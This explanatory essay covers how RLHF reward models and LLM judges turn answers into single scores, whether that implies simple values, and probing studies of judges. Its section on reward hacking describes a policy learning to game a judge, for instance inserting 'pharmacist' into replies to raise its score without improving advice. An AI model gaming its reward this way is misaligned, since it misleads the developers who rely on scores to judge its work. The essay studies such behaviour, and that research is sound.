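# Scalar rewards and the values represented behind them

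## What happens between an answer and its score?

A scalar reward is a single number that a training algorithm uses to measure how good a system's output is. Developers of language models rely on such numbers when no program can directly check the quality they care about, such as whether an explanation is clear or medical advice is suitably cautious. The number usually comes from a second model, which takes the question and answer as input and outputs a score. A *reward model* is a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the procedure built around it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also prompt general-purpose language models to grade answers. Both kinds of grader are *judges*. The *policy* is the model in training, whose answers the judge scores, and a *scalar objective* is a training goal of making the score as large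 as possible.

Whether a single-number score implies that the values behind it are simple, as some critics conclude, depends on what the judge computes to produce the score and how training then uses it.

### From text to one number

Suppose a user asks whether she can combine ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and a policy replies with a paragraph. The reward model takes the question and reply as one string, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the network's layers update in turn. Each layer can use the lists for earlier tokens when it updates a token's list, so the list for "tablets" comes to depend on "blood-pressure" and the rest of the preceding text. These lists are the network's activations, and the pattern of activations that the reward model computes before it gives its score is its *internal representation*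 of the answer.

Information in such a network flows only from left to right, so the last token is the one position whose list can reflect the whole answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the standard design: take the last token's activations at the final layer, a vector h, and pass them through one linear layer. That layer is the *reward head*:

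r = w·h + b

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is another learned number. The head multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. If h were (2, −1, 0.5), w were (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and b were 0.1, the score would be 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Real vectors are much longer. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for images and video on a four-billion-parameter network, in which h has 2,560 entries. A linear head on that network would have 2,561 parameters, so nearly all of the computation happens before the head. Their head is larger, with a middle layer of 1,024 values, but it also outputs one number per answer.

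### Fitting scores to comparisons

Nobody tells a reward model what number an answer deserves. The data are comparisons: an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from picks to numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r can be any number at all, gives the form that reward models use:

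P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice.

| Chosen answer's score minus rejected answer's score | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss |
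|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

The last row shows that most of the correction comes from pairs the model ranks wrongly. The loss for a pair ranked wrongly by two points is about seventeen times the loss for a pair ranked correctly by the same margin.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of −10 and −12, so a score has no absolute meaning. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the loss does not determine how the score of a reply about ibuprofen should compare with the score of a poem.

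The data lose some detail even before training starts. Annotators often record how much better one answer is than another, but Lambert writes that the most common practice is to reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected". For Llama 2, Meta kept some of this detail by adding a margin to the loss, which pushed the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two scores when the preference was strong. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

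The formula also forces answers into a single order. If people pick A over B, B over C and C over A, no three numbers can make all three choices more likely than not. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that human preferences can form such cycles when the choices are complex, and that preferences shift with context and framing. In *Lecture 2*, he calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation".

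### Grades and rubrics

A prompted language model can judge answers without a reward head. The developer writes instructions, and the model generates its verdict as text. Lambert reproduces an early and influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and decide which of two answers is better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. To score a single answer, the developer asks for a grade instead, often a whole number from 1 to 5.

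Just before the judge model writes a whole-number grade, it computes a probability for each possible grade, and these probabilities allow a finer score. Suppose it puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for one reply, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for another. The most likely grade is 4 for both replies, but the averages weighted by probability are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested a version of this averaging on a finer scale. They counted how often a judge's grades conflicted with its own head-to-head verdicts on the same answers, including when it gave two answers equal grades but preferred one of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. The method has since become ordinary. For example, *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the weighted average as the judge's score. An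 average still loses information, because a judge that is certain of a 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 both produce a score of 3.

Prompted judges are easy to set up, but Lambert reports that they tend to do worse than trained reward models on judging benchmarks. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' small trained model narrowly outperformed GPT-5 as a prompted judge, averaging 71.2% against 69.5% across six benchmarks of image and video judging.

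The third common way to produce a score is a *rubric*, a list of weighted, written criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formula. Positive weights mark things the answer should do, and negative weights mark things it should avoid. The judge decides yes or no on each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer handled correctly divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

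A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for advising the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist, 3 for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and −2 for recommending a specific dose. A reply that sends her to the pharmacist and skips the explanation, but earns 2 points by naming no dose, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A reply that gives both the advice and the explanation but also names a dose scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. By choosing these weights, the rubric's author judged the second reply to be better, perhaps without noticing.

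*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that different sets of verdicts can also produce the same total. Under the ibuprofen rubric, a reply that mentions the pharmacist but fails the other two criteria scores 0.5. So does a reply that never mentions the pharmacist but explains the risk and names no dose.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares adding up points with giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. With the second method, the developer doesn't have to tune the weights, because the judge weighs the criteria internally. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), rubric scores often start from the judge's token probabilities on each criterion instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

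### What training does with the number

The simplest use of a score is *best-of-n* sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the software keeps the second. The policy does not change. If the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers, the method becomes rejection sampling. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt for this method.

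Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Yang and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the same four scores, the mean is 0.575 and the standard deviation is about 0.148, so the advantages are −1.18, 1.52, 0.17 and −0.51. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in answers with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

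Subtracting the mean removes any constant the judge adds to the scores for a given prompt. This suits Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. In a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 yield advantages of −1 and 1, as do scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so a tiny difference in the judge's output can change the policy as much as a large one. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from the scores.

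This arithmetic uses neither the judge's internal representation nor the separate verdicts on a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with 402 prompts, an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and groups of eight answers. The judge therefore made about sixty decisions per prompt, from which the policy received eight numbers. The judging cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps.

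Developers often add a *KL penalty*, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then maximizes the average score minus a constant times the divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning began. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

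### Reward hacking and the reference score

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring answers. Choosing the best of 64 answers applies more pressure than choosing the best of four, and a long training run applies more than a short one. *Reward hacking* means raising the training score in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a judge credits the criterion about asking a pharmacist whenever the word "pharmacist" appears. Under enough pressure, a policy may mention pharmacists in every reply about medicines, even when the surrounding advice is wrong. The term does not imply intent on the policy's part. Reward hacking also involves more than a judge's ordinary mistakes, which do limited harm until training or selection favours answers that benefit from them.

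In reward hacking, the training score goes up, so it cannot reveal the problem. Researchers therefore compare the *training score*, which the policy trains on, with a more trusted *reference score*, which they use only to check the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) used an early form of this design, in which a "gold" reward model represented the true objective and the policy trained against a separate proxy. According to Lambert, the true objective in such experiments typically improves early in training and then gets worse while the policy continues to optimize the proxy.

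Mahmoud and colleagues based their reference score on a panel of three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as met or unmet only when all three agreed. The training judge and the panel used the same prompts, answers, rubrics and formula, so their scores could differ only if they judged the criteria differently. When GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training judges, supplied the reward, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off.

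They call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Its members' agreement with human graders was between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard measure, which is about how well human graders agree with one another on comparable benchmarks. Comparing the training score with a reference score can reveal only the errors that the two do not share. If the rubric omits something important, neither score will reflect it.

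### Values in the judge and values in the policy

The word "value" has two meanings in this field, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that papers do not always distinguish them. In reinforcement learning, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward. In discussions of alignment, it is a moral or ethical principle, which is what critics mean when they call the values behind a score simple.

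Moral values could be represented in two different networks, the judge and the policy. The judge's activations might distinguish an honest admission of uncertainty from an evasive one, whatever score it gives. The policy has its own activations, and its weights change during training, while the judge's usually stay fixed. Findings about one network do not carry over to the other. A judge could distinguish honesty from warmth precisely and still, through its scores, train a policy that has only learned to sound warm. A policy could also hold a lot of information about ethics that came from the text it was originally trained on and not from the judge. The argument that a single-number score implies simple values is mainly about the judge, so the most direct evidence for or against it has to come from inside the judge.

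## Does a one-number output mean the values behind it are simple?

Human values are many and they conflict, but it doesn't follow that a judge that reduces an answer to one number can hold only a crude version of them. The number is the output of a function whose input is a whole prompt and answer, and the range of a function (the set of outputs it can produce) doesn't determine how complicated the function is. For example, one function reads a computer program and returns 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. It has only two possible outputs, but no algorithm can compute it for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. A simple function can also produce a very long output, for instance by copying its input a thousand times.

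A one-number output doesn't show whether the values behind it are simple or rich. A judge that counted words would also output one number per answer, and nobody would say it had rich values.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Inferring simple values from a one-number output is appealing partly because the word "simple" can describe an output, a rule or a theory of what is good. A score is a simple output because it is one number. A scoring rule is simple if it can be stated briefly, for example as fixed points for a handful of features. A theory of value is simple if it recognizes only one thing as good in itself, a position philosophers call monism. Pluralists hold that there are several goods and that none of them reduces to another or to some "supervalue".

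A simple output, a simple scoring rule and a single underlying value don't always occur together. A judge that gives 3 points for accuracy and 2 for courtesy has a simple output and a simple rule, but it counts two goods. A strict hedonist, for whom only pleasure matters, counts one. Yet a hedonist judge couldn't score the reply about ibuprofen with a short rule, because it would have to work out from the text what the user will do, what will happen to her and how everyone affected will feel.

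It can also be hard to tell whether a theory really has only one good in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006, revised 2023) points out that "well-being" may be shorthand for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and other things. If so, a theory that values only well-being is not really monist. "Quality" and "helpfulness", the usual labels on a judge's scale, may also be shorthand for several values.

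### Bluntness in two settings

Suppose a judge scores a blunt and a gentle answer to each of two requests, one for a code review and one for a letter of condolence.

| Request | Blunt answer | Gentle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 7 | 5 |
| Condolence letter | 2 | 7 |

A fixed weight on bluntness cannot produce these scores. Suppose the score is a constant for the type of request plus w times B, where B is 1 for a blunt answer and 0 for a gentle one. The code review requires w = 2 and the letter requires w = −5, so no single w fits both. Changing the constants doesn't help, because they cancel when we compare two answers to the same request.

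A rule that lets the two features interact fits without trouble. Let L be 1 for a condolence letter and 0 for a code review:

score = 5 + 2B + 2L − 7BL

The product BL equals 1 only for a blunt condolence letter, which scores 5 + 2 + 2 − 7 = 2. The formula also gives the correct scores for the other three cases. A linear reward head can produce all four scores if earlier layers have computed BL and included it in the head's input vector. The sensitivity to context is then in those earlier layers, and inspecting only the head's weights would miss it.

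The example proves only that such a judge is possible. Whether trained judges compute features of this kind is an empirical matter.

### What a score commits its user to

A scalar score makes the ranking of answers to the same prompt complete and transitive. It is complete because, for any two answers, either one scores higher or they tie. It is transitive because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Anyone who uses a judge's scores to rank answers accepts both properties, however the judge computes the scores, even in cases where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

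Scores also imply exchange rates between goods. Suppose the judge adds one point to a code review for each further bug it identifies. If a gentle review ties with the blunt one by finding two extra bugs, bluntness is worth two bugs. If each specific memory of the dead person adds one point to a condolence letter, a blunt letter needs five more memories than a gentle one to score the same. Anyone who uses the scores accepts these rates, even if nobody has written them down, and the rates can differ from prompt to prompt.

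Training to maximize the average score also implies a position on risk. A policy whose answers score 7 half the time and 3 half the time does as well as one whose answers always score 5. Treating them as equal may be fine for jokes, but it is a substantive choice for advice on drug interactions. This position depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. A developer who dislikes it can rescale the scores to penalize bad answers more, which replaces one position on risk with another.

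Much else drops out, including the judge's reasons and its confidence, as the earlier examples of rubric totals and averaged grades showed.

### Ranking without a single good

Exchange rates between values can look like proof of monism. If a certain amount of bluntness trades for a certain number of bugs, it seems that both must be quantities of one underlying thing.

Ruth Chang's encyclopedia entry *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) counters this inference by separating two ideas. Values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them. Options are *incomparable* if no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Options can still be comparable when the values behind them are incommensurable, because one option can rank above another even if no unit measures how much better it is. In her earlier *Introduction* to an essay collection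 on the subject, Chang writes that one alternative can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units".

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.34 between two reward model scores predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring answer about 91% of the time. Because the gap measures predicted choice, a pluralist can accept it and still deny that accuracy and kindness are amounts of the same thing. The problem arises later, when training averages these numbers as if they measured how good the answers are.

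On Chang's account, every comparison also needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. One stick can be greater than another in length but not in mass. Instructing a judge to choose the better answer to a given question supplies such a consideration. Goods don't have fixed weights in these comparisons. Her example is an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Human life is more important than fine food in almost any choice, but the doctor has made no error, because a balance of goods is part of what matters in living a whole life. The judge in the table above similarly varies the weight of bluntness.

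Other pluralists hold related views. Bernard Williams called the assumption that rational weighing requires a common consideration "at once very powerful and utterly baseless" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism). James Griffin argued that people can place different goods on one scale, by their worth to a person's life, even if the goods share no supervalue.

The entry also notes an obvious worry about Griffin's proposal. If worth to one's life settles every comparison, it seems to be a supervalue, and pluralism seems to have turned into monism. Chang replies that a covering value can be unified enough to support comparisons while its component values stay distinct. That leaves open how the covering value determines the weights of its components. In a reward model, training fits the weights to annotators' choices, which explains where they came from but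 doesn't justify them.

Even if critics are right that a scalar score reflects a single good, the values behind it need not be simple. The philosophical view closest to a reward model is probably that things are valuable because people want them. In the encyclopedia entry's version, a person desires hot baths, donuts and knowledge, and her ranking of them changes with circumstances. Her desires are the only source of value, but they make many things valuable, in a complicated order. Someone could likewise argue that a reward model represents only one good, annotators' approval. To predict approval accurately, the model would still have to track everything annotators approve of and how their approval changes across settings.

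### Options that resist ranking

Ranking options without a common unit of value still assumes that any two options can be compared. Some pairs may not be comparable, and a single score for each option cannot represent that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the standard case, which comes from Joseph Raz. Someone who would do well in either law or music has to decide whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. The legal career seems neither better nor worse than the musical one, but the two don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and most people don't judge that it would be. Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument.

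Numbers can't reproduce these judgments. If neither career scores higher, the two scores are equal, and any increase in one breaks the tie. The same problem arises with two condolence letters, one built around a shared memory and the other around an offer of practical help. Correcting a typo in the first improves it, but hardly makes it better than the second. Yet a judge that scored the two letters equally and rewarded the correction would have to score the corrected letter above the second.

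Philosophers disagree about what such cases show, and so about how much a score distorts. Some hold that one option is always better than, worse than or equal to the other, and that people don't know which. On that view a precise score could be correct, though nobody could check it. Others, including John Broome, attribute the puzzle to vagueness in "at least as good as", which has borderline cases just as "bald" does. A score then draws a sharp line where the concept has none. Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", which holds when two options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. If she is right, a single-number score can't represent a relation that really holds.

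None of these views is about how complex the rule behind the score is, but they do matter for training. A judge might score one of the two letters 7.1 and the other 7.0. Best-of-n sampling would then pick the first letter every time, and GRPO could magnify the gap into a full-sized training signal. The policy would learn to consistently follow the judge's arbitrary preference.

### Disagreement and hidden context

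Disagreement between people disappears in a similar way. Imagine 100 annotators comparing answers A and B. In one group, 50 firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. In another, nobody cares and everyone tosses a coin. Each group picks A about half the time. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of choices that went to A. With p = 1/2 the difference is log 1, which is zero, for both groups. For the indifferent group either answer will do. For the divided group each answer fails half of the readers, and nothing in the scores marks the difference.

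*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's identity is the obvious example, but the instructions they followed and the day of the week can also count.

One illustration is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 20 units of benefit each when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The other 80% have high incomes and find the information a minor nuisance, losing 1 unit each. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so a reward model fitted to them scores the omission higher, by log 4 or about 1.4 points.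 The comparisons record which answer each user prefers, but not how much that user gains or loses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, a reward model trained in the standard way on unlimited data from randomly chosen pairs ranks options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other options. If hidden context acts like random noise that affects all options alike, this ranking normally agrees with the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can disagree when the stakes differ between groups, as in the college example, and even when the majority favours the more beneficial option in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it collects. Because voters can gain by voting tactically under the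 Borda count, annotators who understand the system may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

In the college example, the user's income is hidden context because it appears nowhere in the input. Even a larger network with richer internal representations could not recover it unless the text held some clue. In the table of blunt and gentle answers, by contrast, the prompt showed whether the user wanted a code review or a letter, so a sufficiently rich judge could respond to that context.

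The same paper's experiments used a real dataset with this problem. Annotators had labelled half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the combined data received no information about which standard applied to a given pair. The researchers tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' judgments of which answer was more helpful on ordinary prompts.

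| Comparisons used in training | Output used as the score | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | One number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | One number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Low end of a predicted distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. An answer that looks excellent by one standard and terrible by the other gets a wide distribution. The researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions to penalize wide ones. Without this penalty, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, which was worse than the ordinary reward model.

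The pessimistic score is one number per answer, like the ordinary model's score. The ordinary and distributional models were trained on the same comparisons, without labels for the standard in use. The improvement came from keeping track of disagreement until the last step and then deciding how to count it. This supports the idea that a simple output does not require a simple rule, but the evidence comes from one dataset and a test of scores on fixed pairs of answers. The researchers did not train a policy against the pessimistic score.

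### Reward for agents: Silver against Vamplew

Whether a one-number output implies simple values is a question about the judge that produces the number, but the best-known recent argument over scalar reward is about the system that receives it. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximize reward in its environment, where the reward is a scalar received at each time step. They claim that a rich environment forces an agent to develop many abilities in pursuit of even a plain reward. An agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Their real example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned to balance territory against influence and attack against defence in Go, although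 its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game.

In these examples the reward is simple in every sense, and the complexity develops in the agent. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. But they do claim that a scalar can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, and this claim drew the sharpest reply.

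Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that maximizing a scalar could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but object that weighted sums of scores can't capture every sensible trade-off. Suppose one answer scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on caution, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always totals 4 and at least one of the other two totals 5 or more, so no choice of weights ranks the balanced answer first.

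This is a sound objection to a linear rule. A judge could instead score each answer by the lower of its two marks, giving 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced answer would win and the output would still be a single number. This fix is harder for an agent that collects rewards over many steps, because adding up rewards is linear, and the lower of two totals is not generally the sum of the lower marks at each step. Theorists have proved more generally that step-by-step scalar rewards can express some preferences over behaviour but not others.

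Vamplew and colleagues also cite lexicographic orderings, in which one good has absolute priority and another only breaks ties. They are right that no scalar can represent such an ordering when both goods vary continuously. Each level of the first good would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of the second, and the line cannot contain that many non-overlapping stretches. A scalar can represent the ordering if each good has finitely many levels. For example, if safety and helpfulness each run from 0 to 10 in whole points, then 11 × safety + helpfulness reproduces the priority exactly, because one point of safety adds 11 and helpfulness can differ by at most 10.

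A scalar score can give safety absolute priority when two answers are compared, but that priority is lost when policies are compared by their average scores. If one safety point adds 11 points to the score, a policy that takes a 10% risk of losing one gives up 1.1 points on average, and two extra points of helpfulness more than offset that loss. A developer who wants safety to come first without exception therefore has reason to worry about a scalar objective, however subtle the judge.

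The argument from biology is less decisive. Some brain regions seem to represent the value of different things in a "common currency", but their relative values change. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. Vamplew and colleagues take this to limit any single-objective account. A fixed set of weights couldn't accommodate these changes, but a scalar function can if hunger is one of its inputs, just as a judge can weigh bluntness differently after reading the prompt.

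An agent rewarded with one scalar might construct several objectives of its own. Evolution, for example, selects for reproductive success, and it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, company and sex. Taste receptors reward an animal immediately for eating a nutrient whose benefit to reproduction comes much later. An artificial agent might similarly find events that predict its external reward and build internal rewards around them. Some researchers have improved learning by splitting a single reward into several correlated ones. Silver and colleagues similarly note that agents can learn rich secondary signals from a sparse reward.

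Neither side holds that a scalar reward must produce an agent with simple motives. Vamplew and colleagues have practical reasons for not relying on a scalar reward to produce an agent with several objectives. The agent would have to change its own internal structure to acquire them, and they think designers can more easily specify several rewards directly. They add that an agent with explicit objectives could explain which trade-off it had made, while an agent with one objective can report little more than that its action maximized reward.

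In the evolutionary example, animals reproduce by pursuing food, sex and company. Vamplew and colleagues note that the animals need not represent reproduction as a goal at all. Similarly, a policy trained on one number could end up with several motives, none of which is the quality the number was supposed to measure.

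## What do judges represent that their scores leave out?

Researchers study what trained judges compute before giving a score in two ways. They look in the activations for information that the score leaves out, or they alter the activations and see how the score changes. Both methods find that judges represent more than their scores express. Some of what they find is bias, though, and answer length explains much of the most striking result.

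### Coarse and unstable grades

The least controversial loss of information occurs when a prompted judge writes a whole-number grade. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models grade answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each with random sampling. Even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most frequent grade only 70–80% of the time. The grades also bunched near the top of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B gave a higher grade to the answer GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same grade in another 42.5%.

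They then tried three finer scores. The first was the probability-weighted average of the possible grades. The second was the probability that the judge would reply "yes" when asked if the answer was good. The third came from a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations without changing the model. Their probe took a weighted sum of the activations just before the judge wrote its grade. The table shows how often each score put the preferred answer first, averaged over ten sets of answer pairs, with ties in the written grades broken at random.

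| Judge | Written grade (1–10) | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Scores based on Qwen3's probabilities over grades were worse than the grades it wrote, but scores based on its activations were better than both. The improvement is modest and did not extend to rating answers one at a time, where the probe on Phi-4 correlated with reference ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.59 for the written grade.

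### When the verdict is wrong

When a judge rates two answers as tied, its activations may still contain a distinction between them. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked whether a judge's activations also contain enough information to identify the better answer when the judge picks the worse one. They studied 64 open-weight models on 14 existing datasets. Their central test uses the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs each good answer with a worse one that looks better on the surface.

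Fifty judges compared the pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order of the answers can sway a judge. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. On LLMBar's easier pairs, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

For each judge, a probe was then trained on the human labels and tested on held-out pairs. The probe compresses the activations to 48 numbers and learns one weight for each, plus a constant. It matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

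| Method on adversarial LLMBar | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Always picking the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe | 0.846 |
| Probe with surface features removed | 0.686 |
| The same controlled probe, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

A rule that always picks the shorter answer scores within five points of the probe. Most of the probe's advantage over the verdicts could therefore come from learning that shorter answers tend to win on this benchmark.

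To separate length from content, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length and formatting, and used regression to remove their influence before training the probe. Accuracy fell to 0.686. When they shuffled the labels at random, leaving no real pattern to learn, accuracy fell to 0.507, and the controlled probe beat its shuffled counterpart for all 50 judges. In a second check using only pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts scored 0.482.

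The activations therefore contain some information about which answer is better that the verdicts don't express, and 0.686 is a fairer measure of that information than 0.846. But even 0.686 excludes only the surface features that Mukherjee and Sitaram measured. If the good and bad answers also differ in subtler points of style, the probe can still use those differences.

### Where the gap closes

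Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the comparison on eight sets of answer pairs. The second column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
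| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| hh-rlhf | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The probe beat the judges' raw verdicts from a single presentation order on all eight, raising average accuracy from 0.577 to 0.721. Showing each pair in both orders achieves a third of that gain without a probe, raising average accuracy to 0.625.

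The remaining gain is concentrated where length predicts the label. For a simpler probe, the gain over the raw verdict rose with the accuracy of the length classifier, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore recommend running the length classifier first and reading the activations only if it scores above about 0.75. They call this threshold a rule of thumb because it is based on eight benchmarks.

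On hh-rlhf, a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe did slightly worse than the averaged verdict, and neither reached 0.6. The gap between them closed because the probe couldn't predict the labels either, so the result isn't evidence that the verdict expressed everything the judge represented. The same is true of JudgeBench, where published results also conflict. Girrbach and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.90 there for a probe on Qwen3 14B. They trained it on different data, but the difference is too large to rely on either figure without a replication.

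Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric. They predicted that a probe would add nothing here, because with no second answer to compare, length and position can't bias the choice. The probe did add nothing on two human-graded datasets in Indian languages. On the first, the judges' scores correlated with the human grades at −0.006 and the probe's scores at 0.017. On the second, the correlations were 0.013 and −0.053. This is weak support for the prediction, because the judges' scores were almost unrelated to the human grades. That left plenty of room for improvement, but the probe's scores were no better.

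The probes also depended heavily on the benchmark that supplied their labels. On a benchmark left out of training, they beat the verdict in only one case out of eight, although pooling several datasets produced a small gain of 0.03. If the activations contained one general signal for "the better answer", a probe trained on one benchmark should also work on others. However, Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on a single large collection of preference pairs, and these worked reasonably well across ten benchmarks. A general signal may therefore exist but require more varied data to find.

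### Decodable, causal, used

Discussions of such findings often run together three claims that Mukherjee and Sitaram keep apart:

- Information is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations.
- Activations are *causal* if changing them changes the verdict.
- Information is *used* if the judge relied on it in reaching that verdict.

Suppose a judge scores the reply about ibuprofen. A probe might detect from the judge's activations whether the reply recommends consulting a pharmacist, and changing those activations might change the score. The judge's original score could still have come from the reply's length.

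Mukherjee and Sitaram established the second claim by intervening on 41 judges. In the main test, they ran a judge on a pair of answers, ran it again with the answers swapped, and copied the activations at one layer from the second run into the first. If the verdict flipped, that layer already contained enough information to decide it. The median judge's verdict first flipped reliably 58% of the way through the network, but applying the model's own output layer to intermediate activations did not reveal the final verdict until 91% of the way through. These depths are approximate because the test used ten positions in each network and 8 to 12 pairs per judge, but the flip came first in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. Apparently, a judge's middle layers settle the verdict in a form that the output layer cannot decode until later layers have processed it.

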